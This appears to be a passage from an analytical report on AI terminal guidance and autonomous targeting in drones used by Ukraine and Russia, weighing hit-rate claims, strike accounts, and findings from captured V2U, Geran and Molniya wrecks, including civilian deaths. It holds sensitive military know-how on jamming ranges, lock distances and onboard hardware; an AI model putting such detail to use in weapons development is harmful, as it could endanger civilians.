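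Even when video clearly shows a hit, it can be hard to tell whether the guidance caused it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a strike by the Clear Eyes drone unit of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade in which the radio link was patchy but the target lock held and the drone dived on a Russian vehicle. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, published by Euromaidan Press, describes what looks like the same operation and reports that the crew switched on the AI only after the initial hit. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, said in the article that such systems are most useful when the target is already burning and clearly visible. Software used for follow-up strikes on such easy targets will have a high hit rate. Units can also earn bonus points for guided strikes, which gives them a reason to report strikes as guided.

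### How much of the gain belongs to the software

Terminal guidance probably improves hit rates somewhat. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers usually protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and most modules can lock on from at least 400 metres. The pilot can therefore hand control to the module before the drone enters the jammed zone.

Jajcay's log gives a rough upper limit on what guidance could achieve. If it had saved all of the 31 percent of sorties his team lost to enemy jamming, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent, or to about 68 percent if the saved drones' warheads had failed as often as those on his other drones. Guidance might also have saved a few drones that pilots crashed or that lost their link for other reasons. But large jammers can cut the link long before a drone is close enough to lock on. For a team like his, CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 percent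 would mean that guidance saved nearly all the sorties otherwise lost to jamming.

A comparison of units before and after they get modules would mix the software's effect with those of other changes. Fitting a module often means replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, and a better picture helps the pilot even before he locks on. Crews may also choose different targets. "Michael", who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, tested guidance a couple of times and found the results inconclusive, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. He said in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) that acquiring targets is especially hard in summer. If a unit works without guidance in July and with it in December, any improvement may be partly due to bare trees, or the winter weather may hide a real improvement.

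Pilot skill matters just as much. Michael said a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could match an 80 percent hit rate. CSIS found that soldiers learn the guided mode in less than a day, while Jajcay describes a five-week basic FPV course whose graduates still need experience. The software may therefore help beginners greatly but good pilots hardly at all, and an average across a brigade would depend on how many of each it has.

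Ukraine could settle much of this with a randomized trial. A unit could fit the module to every drone, switch it on or off at random before launch, record every flight and have someone who doesn't know the setting judge the video. Telling a 40 percent hit rate from a 60 percent one would take roughly 95 flights with the guidance on and 95 with it off, a tiny number by the standards of this war. Commanders may not want to switch off something they think works, but the makers have had plenty of chances to publish similar trials from their own test ranges.

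### Guidance or fibre

Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee who now runs the company A19Lab, thinks Ukraine backed the weaker technology. He told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones "turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting". Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, found that the software worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Volkov said that trees interfere with it and that it can misidentify shiny puddles as vehicles. Bondar, whose report people quote as proof, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

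Sellers' opinions tend to change with what they are selling. In March 2025 Oleksii Babenko, the head of the drone maker Vyriy, said machine vision was developing more slowly than expected. In September, while launching a drone with TFL-1, he called AI a truly effective tool. The software may well have improved in those six months, but he also had a new product to sell. Not all the critics are neutral either. Viktor Sakharchuk of Twist Robotics, which develops its own guidance, says interest collapsed between March and June 2024 because another company sold cheap kits without training. Bad kits probably did put soldiers off, but Sakharchuk also has a commercial reason to blame a competitor.

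Two users have spoken more favourably of the newer modules, though neither gave a hit rate. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade, called TFL-1 "a truly effective system" in an announcement by its maker, which Hubina reported. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), "Mex", a pilot apparently in the same brigade, recalled a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank and said it would have been impossible to hit without guidance.

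Purchases are only slightly better evidence than praise when the modules are this cheap. The unit in Le Monde's account ordered 30 more after its ten successful launches, and Nemesis bought 100, which would have cost at most $10,000. About 20 brigades were using TFL-1 by November 2025, which is stronger evidence because soldiers had dropped the earlier kits within months. Axe (2026) goes further in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, arguing that guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. Most of the sceptics quoted here spoke before this wider adoption, so their views may be out of date, but Axe gives no hit rate to show that they are.

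Nobody in this dispute gives a hit rate for fibre-optic drones, so Goncharuk's claim is as hard to check as the makers' claims. But if a fibre-optic drone costs twice as much as a plain radio model and a guided one costs 10 percent more, the fibre-optic drone has to hit about 1.8 times as often as the guided one to match its cost per hit. If the guided drone hits half the time, the fibre-optic drone would need to hit 91 percent of the time. A commander may gladly pay extra to hit a target that will be gone in two minutes, or to let the pilot see what he is about to hit. Many units can't get enough cable, so their practical choice is between a guided drone and an ordinary radio one.

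The better choice probably also depends on the mission. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, says AI targeting works best at 40 to 120 kilometres against fixed, valuable targets such as radars. She says units generally avoid it near the front, where strikes need more precision and are more likely to hit their own side.

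## What reporters and Ukrainian pilots describe at the front

Accounts of single strikes show what a crew decides before it hands over control to the drone, and how soon afterwards the crew can no longer stop it. They can't establish how often guided drones hit.

### The warehouse at Borysivka

The clearest account of a combat strike with a broken link comes from Borysivka, a small occupied village on the Russian border, in 2025. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses there. Chivers writes that Russian jammers stopped a Ukrainian pilot's first two attacks, both with ordinary FPV drones. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, from the National Guard's 13th Khartiia Brigade, made the third attempt. They used a Bumblebee, a small two-camera quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

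One of the cameras high above the village focused on the eastern side of a building. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that it was the right one. Lipa said "Locked in" and flipped a switch, and the drone dived on its own. It lost its signal on the way down but kept correcting its course, then hit an outside wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the impact. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, though Lipa expected the Russians to move out.

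This is better evidence than the video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted, because here the signal failed after the crew had handed over control. But a warehouse is large and stationary, so an autopilot that only held its course might also have hit it, as with the tank strike of March 2024. One success after two failures also does not prove much about which drone is better. The jamming may have been weaker on the third attempt, and terrain could have cut the Bumblebee's signal as easily as a jammer.

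The crew made all its checks before the dive. Two people compared the building with a map, and a hurried FPV pilot may take less care.

Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet, and pilots told The New York Times that the drones had flown thousands more since. Neither figure shows how many hit their targets. Russian specialists who took apart a damaged Bumblebee admired its electronics, noted the faults of a prototype and predicted that the technology would prove itself. But technicians, including the captain who brings new equipment into the Khartiia brigade, said that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

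### What Mex and Zhluktenko say about target lock

Mex, the pilot who credited guidance with his 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank, said his system's makers had trained it on motorcycles, cars and so on (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). He said that if he sets the mark "2-3 kilometres away from the car" during the approach, the software adjusts to it. He presumably means that he can mark a car from that distance, which would match or exceed the longest lock range any maker advertises.

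His remark also suggests that the software shifts a rough mark onto the nearest object it recognises. That saves the pilot some precise aiming when there is one car on the road, but if two cars are close together, the software might determine which one the drone attacks unless the pilot can correct it. Mex doesn't mention such a correction, but Heorhii Volkov of the Clear Eyes unit told CEPA, in *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, that operators have to double-check automatic locks because they sometimes fall on puddles. Mex gives the only account of the tank strike, and he doesn't say whether the drone lost its link.

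Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, says the Hornet strike drone can lose its link to the pilot without being jammed. The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone controlled through a Starlink satellite terminal, and its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive or a hard turn. He finds target lock very useful for this reason, because the drone can finish the attack itself, according to UNIAN's report on his August 2026 interview with Business Insider.

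So the attack itself can cut the link, even if the connection was perfect until then. Whether the drone then continues its attack is a design choice. Origin Robotics, a Latvian firm that supplies Ukraine, told Business Insider that its Blaze interceptor destroys itself if it loses its connection, though Blaze hunts other drones, so its makers face a different problem from those who build strike drones.

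### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bomber bases with FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia. According to Ukrainian officials, trucks took wooden containers holding 117 drones to positions near the bases, and the container roofs opened by remote control. An attack on a fifth base failed when munitions exploded on the way there.

*SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), describes a mix of manual control and AI. The SBU said that some drones that lost their signal switched to using AI to follow a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached and touched a designated target. According to Business Insider, as relayed by UNIAN, the warheads went off when the drones detected targets. The difference matters because a fuze that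 fires on contact is old technology, while a warhead that fires on detection would depend on software to identify the target. The SBU's own wording should count for more than the relayed version.

Even "using AI" may mean very little here. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence publisher Janes, identified ArduPilot Mission Planner in the control footage. This software can send a drone along stored waypoints without anyone steering. Janes thought operators probably took manual control near the aircraft. According to UNN, the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said each pilot had a specific aircraft to attack and a terrain model for the route. People had therefore picked the targets before take-off. A drone that lost contact could follow its stored route to the right parking stand without recognising anything, and would go there even if the bomber had moved.

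No one has confirmed how many drones lost their signal, whether any of those hit an aircraft, or whether their software could tell a bomber from the concrete around it. The SBU's damage figures are some reason to be cautious about the rest of its account. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but Janes counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, and US officials told Reuters that up to 20 had been hit and around 10 destroyed (*Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Analysts can check aircraft damage against satellite images, but those images can't show what a drone's software did after the drone lost its signal.

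### Hunting trucks behind the front

In 2026 attention moved to attacks on the roads that supply Russian forces in occupied Ukraine, and the Hornet became the best-known drone of this campaign. Perennial Autonomy, Schmidt's American company, makes both the Hornet and the Bumblebee. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 Observers report carried by Modern Ghana, lists the Hornet's wingspan as two metres, its payload as 4.5 kilograms and its price as $6,000. Crews launch it from a catapult.

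Reports differ on how far these strikes reach. The France 24 team examined 13 published strike videos and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press gives a range of up to 150 kilometres for a Hornet that Russian forces captured. The First Corps Azov of the National Guard said in May that it was patrolling roads up to 160 kilometres behind the line, and an anonymous officer from the same corps later claimed 250 kilometres with modified drones. Strikes at around 100 kilometres are well supported, but the 250-kilometre figure comes only from that officer.

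Reports differ more on who picks the target, and some of them describe different drones. The Associated Press (2026) visited the command post of the K-2 brigade in the Kharkiv region, whose pilots fly a cheap fixed-wing drone called the Dart over Starlink. Another team launches it from more than 200 kilometres away and hands control to the pilots, who watch the roads through a thermal camera for up to four hours. When a vehicle appears, they send the drone into its dive themselves.

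K-2 launched 800 mid-range drones in May, and 650 of them, or 81 percent, hit their intended targets. A pilot called Pharaon said the rate had been about two in ten a few months earlier. The report mentions no guidance software and credits the satellite link, especially since SpaceX had cut off Russian forces' unauthorised use of Starlink. The count is larger than any available for guided FPV drones, and the hit rate matches what people usually promise from AI. If the count is right, a reliable connection can improve a drone's hit rate as much as software that guides it without a link.

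Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes a different routine at a launch site in eastern Ukraine. A soldier used a laptop to program a target into each drone, a Ukrainian model nicknamed Drakosha, before the crew launched it from a slingshot. The unit was targeting field bases, ammunition depots and air defences. An air-defence launcher is more likely than a depot to have moved by the time the drone arrives, and the report doesn't specify what the drone does if its target is gone.

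The Azov officer gave the most detailed account of the Hornet, in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit gets a section of road and sends drones there in what he called "hunting mode". Intelligence officers say which vehicles and cargoes matter most. The software can then recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved, though his unit's policy is that the operator decides. The Hornet makes a locked attack if the operator approves the target, but without that approval it carries out a bounded search, with the section of road as the search area and the type of vehicle as the target class.

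He said his unit can use the second option "if necessary", but not how often, if ever, it does. He also said that automation lets crews launch several drones at once. He estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about a tenth of the Russian effort against drones, and that nets, interceptors and men with shotguns make up much of the rest. If that is right, saving operators' time may be a stronger reason than jamming to let the software choose. An operator flying four drones at once also has less time to look at each target.

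Ukraine's defence ministry gives another account of the handover in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Operators fly the drone to a designated target grid, where the software takes over, recognises and marks equipment, and puts the drone into a dive. Elsewhere the ministry insists that a human makes the final decision. Both can be true if the operator confirms the marked target over a working link. If the link is already lost, either the drone doesn't attack or it attacks an object that nobody has specifically approved.

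George Barros of ISW told France 24 that the Hornet can select a Russian truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army didn't answer. A Russian military blogger wrote that the Hornet flies low along the roads, identifies its target and attacks before anyone can react, but people in a truck couldn't tell whether the drone was guiding itself or had an alert pilot.

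Some drones also have automatic navigation, which people easily confuse with automatic attack. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that the best medium-range drones of Ukraine's special operations forces switch to a backup system that matches the terrain below when they lose contact with their operator. This system keeps the drone on course, but a person or other software still has to choose the target. Other drones in the campaign depend more on their pilots. According to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026), operators fly the FP-1 and FP-2 by satellite or a radio network, and Russian jamming can interrupt their control.

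### What the crew decides, and until when

In all these accounts, people decide when to launch the drone, where to send it and what type of target it should attack. The accounts differ on whether a person or the drone picks the individual target, and on how late a person can call off the attack. The final column below is partly inference, since few of the people interviewed mention aborting.

| Attack | Who picks the target | When the crew can no longer stop it |
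|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee at Borysivka | Lipa and Bober, from live video and a map | When the signal drops in the dive, if not already at the switch |
| K-2's Darts | The pilot, from live video | When Starlink fails |
| Drakosha | People, before launch | Not reported |
| Azov's Hornets | The operator by policy, though the software can | When the link fails, which the dive can cause |
| Spiderweb drones that lost signal | Planners, before launch | When the signal fails, possibly early in the flight |

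Once a drone has locked onto a target, it usually flies only briefly without operator control. Euromaidan Press gives the Hornet a dive speed of 200 to 300 kilometres an hour, so one that loses its link 500 metres from a truck arrives six to nine seconds later. Not much can change in that time, although a bus can come round a bend. A drone that searches for targets alone could be outside its operator's control for much longer, because a Hornet can stay in the air for up to two hours.

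Ukrainian specialists disagree about how close drones are to carrying out a whole attack without a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews in 2026, concludes that no weapon yet combines navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. But one interviewee, a drone developer called Walrus, said both sides already have this capability and don't use it widely. The Hornet, as the Azov officer describes it, also sounds much like such a weapon. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since a drone that an operator flies to a road before it hunts for targets on its own is only partly autonomous.

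An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though their developers had trained them on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He did not say how often the drones identified false targets. But a unit that loses good targets by trusting the software has a practical reason to let a person look first, whatever the rules require.

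### How many are in use

Use of AI drones has grown a lot since June 2025, when ISW found neither side using them at scale, though the published figures count different things. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of targeting systems and fitted some of them to thousands of drones. By the end of that year, NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules. In 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reported that there were more than 70 systems and that more than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones.

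The module count is the most informative of these, since 70 systems could mean 7,000 drones or 700,000. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so 50,000 modules were enough for about a quarter of one month's drones, or roughly 2 percent of the year's. Other makers also supplied modules, so the true share was higher, but how much higher is unknown.

A defence source told Rozouvan, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September 2026, or about 110 a day. The source also said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims rest on this one unnamed source, and "AI targeting" could mean anything from a pilot locking onto a target to the software picking a truck itself. Rozouvan places the strikes inside Russia, whereas most of the detailed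 accounts describe roads in occupied Ukraine.

Fully piloted drones were still far more numerous at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds, according to The New York Times. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Business Insider found in August that humans mostly remained at the controls, and the ministry's stated aim of putting computer vision and AI on every front-line drone implies that many still lack them. Piloted drones are probably still the majority, though likely by a smaller margin.

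### What visiting reporters miss

The units that host reporters are some of Ukraine's best. AP calls K-2 one of the country's most elite drone units. A tired crew with a badly fitted module and a poor camera could have a very different experience of target lock, and journalists are less likely to visit it. The accounts are also less independent than they appear, because one brigade, Khartiia, supplied the crew at Borysivka, the commander CEPA interviewed and some of the Hornet videos.

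Published video is also selective, because units have good reason to show successful strikes and leave out failures, such as a drone that followed a puddle. The analysts counted 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May 2026, while K-2 alone claimed 650 hits that month. K-2's figure includes other kinds of target, but the public record clearly contains only a fraction of the strikes.

Even a reporter sitting beside the pilot sees only the screen, which may not show whether the software is set to wait for approval after the link fails. Once the video cuts out, the crew may not know what the drone hit unless another drone is watching. A reporter on the Ukrainian side also can't visit a site 100 kilometres behind the Russian front to check whether the drone hit the wrong truck.

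None of these reporters worked with a Russian crew. Russian soldiers and bloggers describe being hunted by Hornets, but investigators have relied mainly on intercepted video and wreckage to learn what Russia's own drones can do without a pilot.

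## What captured Russian drones reveal

Investigators who open a downed drone can identify its computer, cameras and radios, and can sometimes extract images and code from its memory. They infer from these what the drone could do. They usually can't recover the order its crew received or the settings the crew chose, and they can rarely tell why the drone flew at one object rather than another.

### What a circuit board can prove

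A missing part is often the most useful finding. If a drone has no antenna and no modem, no pilot could have steered it by radio, so either someone chose its target before launch or its software did. An antenna can snap off in a crash, but crash damage is unlikely to explain several wrecks with the same parts missing. Parts that are present prove less. A modem shows only that a pilot could have taken part, and a powerful computer shows only that software could have chosen the target.

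The type of computer in a captured drone is a rough clue to what the drone can do. In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that a credit-card-sized computer such as a Raspberry Pi 4 is enough for navigation by camera and for target lock. Finding and classifying targets takes a stronger one, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. But similar hardware can do different jobs. In a Geran-5, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) found a small Chinese computer that compared camera pictures with stored ones to keep the drone on its route. According to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*, HUR had earlier found a similar unit in a Gerbera-2, where it watched for interceptors.

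The sample is also skewed, because a drone that works blows itself up and examiners mostly get the ones that failed or were shot down. Russia makes their work harder by hiding the markings on chips. One drone intercepted in 2026 had a separate detonation circuit that would destroy it if someone opened the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026).

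Most published findings come from HUR. Its War & Sanctions website listed 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems by August 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Geran-4* (2026). The site is mainly useful for tracing who made the parts. Many claims about how the drones behave come from one defence adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov. He has handled many of the wrecks, but he and HUR both work for Ukraine.

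Independent findings are much rarer. In the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) counts 705 AI-relevant components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and attributes 57 percent of the processors to American firms. She interpreted the evidence independently, using open sources and interviews, but did not take drones apart herself.

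### Lancet, Boomerang and Tyuvik

Public knowledge of the Lancet's target lock comes mostly from its maker, its operators and video. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation of the 2023 claims beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. Bondar later found a more specific clue in an interview with a Lancet operator, who said he can switch on a feature he called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. She traced the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that the maker, ZALA Aero, uses on civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires. She concludes that both kinds of drone run the same software. Her inference from the name is reasonable, but only matching code from a wreck would confirm it.

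In the Lancet attacks Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where a human crew still selects the target and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. ZALA Aero credits the Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in the footage looked more like a human pilot's.

The Boomerang may also be able to lock onto targets. An anonymous source in the Russian defence industry told the state news agency TASS that the operator marks the target and the drone tracks it by contrast. DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* (2025) gives a lock range of 200 metres for early versions and one kilometre for later ones. As with some Ukrainian modules, the operator can shift the aiming point during the approach, for example to a tank's track or a particular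 window.

Much less is public about the Tyuvik. EurAsian Times describes it as a small, "AI-powered" flying wing built to destroy armoured vehicles, with a range of 30 kilometres and a top speed of 180 kilometres an hour. These details don't show whether the operator or the drone picks the target. The operator probably does, as with the Lancet and the Boomerang, but this is a guess because no one has published an examination of a Tyuvik.

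### The V2U and its missing modem

The V2U is the first Russian drone whose wreckage supports a stronger claim. HUR first spotted it in September 2024 at a public event in Kazan, and its first known combat use was in February 2025 in the Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. By mid-May, Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day. The propeller-driven loitering munition takes off from a catapult and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead. It is probably the drone that ISW described in 2025 as selecting targets without an operator's approval.

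Inside the V2U, HUR found a Jetson Orin module, a 128-gigabyte drive, a high-quality camera, a downward-facing laser rangefinder and a single satellite navigation module. HUR thinks the drone navigates by comparing the camera's view with terrain pictures on the drive. The laser measures height above the ground, so the drone may also match the rise and fall of the land against a stored profile. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* takes the single satellite module as a sign that Russia had largely given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. These inferences from the parts are sensible but unconfirmed.

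HUR also says the V2U can search for and select targets on its own. Bondar reports that it runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, and recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. She says it relies on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is puzzling, because YOLOv5 normally gives each object it finds a class label. If the V2U uses the network in the normal way, its software contains a list of target classes that an examiner could read. Neither HUR's published findings nor Bondar's report includes such a list.

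Accounts of the V2U conflict on whether a pilot can control it. HUR's parts list of June 2025 includes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that a pilot could use it to fly the drone by hand over the mobile network. But in September Beskrestnov wrote that he had seen a third captured V2U without a modem, which left it with no communication channel. Bondar's dates help to reconcile these accounts, since the drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems and those from October and November had none.

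Both accounts are probably right about different production batches, and Russia removed the modem some time in the summer, but the published sample is too small to be sure. The accounts also don't always specify whether the examiners had the strike version or the reconnaissance version, which has a parachute for landing and extra batteries instead of a warhead. In January 2026 the Ukrainian news site Telegraf still listed remote control by modem among the V2U's features, but also quoted Beskrestnov's finding that the modem was gone.

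The missing modem rules out a pilot, but it doesn't prove that the software chose the target, because the parts inside would look the same if planners had chosen it before launch. Telegraf reported that a V2U hit an industrial area in Kharkiv on 1 January 2026, and Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) says V2Us attacked petrol stations in the city that May. Factories and petrol stations don't move, so planners could have picked each one in advance. Beskrestnov describes looser tasking, in which the crew gives the drone a direction and a type of object to attack, such as the first warehouse it sees.

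### The market at Velykyi Burluk

Beskrestnov's account of one attack suggests that V2Us have themselves selected civilians as targets. He reported that seven of the drones struck Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, in May 2025. By his account, they detected a cluster of vehicles near a branch of the parcel company Nova Poshta and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets. Before diving, they formed a circle, identifying each other by the colours on their wings.

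None of the accounts of this attack gives a number of dead or wounded. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, states that attacks on markets injured people, but it doesn't name the place or the victims. AI generated the entry's text from news articles of September 2025, by which time Beskrestnov had mentioned V2U attacks on crowds at a market, so the entry shouldn't count as a second source.

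The evidence that the drones chose the market themselves is mostly their behaviour. Seven aircraft flying in formation would have needed several pilots working closely together, which makes software a plausible explanation. Bondar writes that the drones deviated from a planned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians, which would be strong evidence, but she doesn't explain how anyone learned what the plan was.

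The modem is the main reason for doubt. V2Us recovered in June and July still had one, so those that attacked in May probably did too, and a village with a working parcel office probably had mobile coverage. Pilots could therefore have steered some or all of the drones. Alternatively, planners could have chosen the parcel office in advance as a place where vehicles gather, and programmed the drones to circle so that they could attack together. John Hardie of Long War Journal said his reading of the incident assumes both that the targets were civilian and that the drones identified them autonomously. If so, he wrote, the software may have misclassified civilian vehicles as military ones, or its makers may have programmed it to accept both. A readable memory from one of the seven drones could help decide between these explanations, but none of the accounts mentions one.

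### Shaheds with cameras, and a Lancet in Kyiv

In June 2025, HUR found a camera in the nose of a Geran-2 shot down in the Sumy region, with an Nvidia Jetson computer behind it. Volný's *Rusko nasadilo kamikadze drony s AI, které si samy najdou cíl* also lists a video encoder and an antenna that resists jamming, and counts 97 foreign components in total. United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that HUR believed the computer enabled target recognition and terminal guidance.

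Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov went much further, claiming that the drone, known as the MS001, selects the most valuable target itself and strikes "without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The parts don't show that, and Frontliner mentions an onboard radio control system, which suggests that a pilot had some role. A year later, Beskrestnov said that software choosing its own targets was still in the early stages of combat testing on both sides (tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*). In July 2026 he called full automation of the Shahed "only a matter of time" in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*. If Beskrestnov was right, Klochkov's claim was at least premature.

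By then the name "Geran Seeker" had appeared. Volný traces its first official Russian use to 15 June 2026, when the defence ministry announced a strike on a former factory in Kharkiv. He warns that reports apply the label to at least three aircraft. Beskrestnov describes the Seeker as equipment that Russia can fit to several versions of the Geran, most often the jet-powered Geran-4. It has several cameras and a mesh modem, a radio that can pass signals through other drones so that a pilot can fly the drone from far away. Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti ar jaunu modifikāciju padarījuši savus "Shahed" dronus vēl bīstamākus* adds that the Seeker's computer is a Raspberry Pi.

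In Pitsuriak's *“Flash” spoke about the features of the “Shahed” variant*, Beskrestnov says the Seeker's pilot can lock onto a railway locomotive from a kilometre away, after which a weak jammer on the locomotive does not protect it. At the Geran-4's speed of about 500 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes roughly seven seconds. The hardware in a Geran-5 that came down almost intact in a field fits this kind of locked attack well. HUR examined the drone and found a tracker and a mesh modem, with electronics identical to those of the latest Geran-4 Seeker.

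The newest Geran-4 also has Susanin, the picture-matching system that keeps the Geran-5 on its route, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*. HUR describes Susanin only as a navigation system, like the terrain matching on Ukraine's medium-range drones.

The evidence is less clear for the Lancet whose debris fell in central Kyiv in 2026. The analyst Oleksii Hetman said that such drones carry a photograph or short video of an object and search for it without any outside signal, according to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*. He was describing how these drones work in general, not the parts found in Kyiv, and his explanation leaves open whether a person or the drone chooses the target. The files on board could show whether the drone was searching for a particular building that a person had picked or for any building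 of a certain kind.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a Russian drone choosing its own target involves the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. Ordinary Molniyas make locked attacks. Bondar writes that their software follows a high-contrast moving object without identifying it. On 3 July 2026, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) relayed Beskrestnov's report of a version that had only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna.

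Three days later, one of a group of about six Molniyas killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to the Ukrainian investigators' reconstruction, operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, and its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, when it was close (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

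This evidence reveals more than anything published on the V2U. The drones had no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Their Nvidia modules weren't encrypted, so officials could view the terrain pictures and study the code. They said the code showed what types of target the drones had learned to recognise and attack. Times reporters photographed the modules in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from their photos that they were Jetson Orins.

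That confirms the computer, but readers have only the officials' word for the code. The Times article also doesn't show the drone that killed the three people. The two wrecks came from other drones, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. Accounts of the hardware differ too. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* names the computer in a recovered Molniya as a FlyCore FC-202 board. That drone may have come from a different batch, or one board may fly the aircraft while another analyses the picture.

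The drone also missed. Kramer reports that it crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station and that the shrapnel killed people nearby. The software may well have picked the tanks, but people had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and that choice put civilians in danger whatever the drone did next. This looks like a bounded search over a very small area. "Guided entirely by AI" is a fair description of the steering, but it leaves out the most important decision, the human choice of where to attack.

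Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She had described the attack at Velykyi Burluk in her own report four months earlier, so she presumably doesn't count it as one.

### What limits the examiners found

The Zaporizhzhia code is the closest thing to a documented software limit in these drones. If the program attacks only the types of object it was trained to recognise, its training limits which classes of target it can attack. The crew may also use a setting to permit only one of a dozen types that the network recognises. Officials haven't published the code, so outsiders can't check which types it recognises or whether it has such a setting.

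Limits on area are even less clear. Mediafax reports that the Molniya flies between preset waypoints and then begins its search. The terrain pictures probably restrict where the drone can navigate accurately but wouldn't necessarily stop it from attacking something outside that area. None of these examinations describes a boundary that would make a drone end its search.

They also don't describe a timeout. The V2U's battery lasts up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, but that is a physical limit. It is also unknown what a drone does when it finds no target. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia came down without exploding, which could be due to a deliberate safeguard or a faulty fuze. The detonation circuit under the Molniya's cover protects Russia's secrets and only adds to the danger for whoever finds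 the drone.

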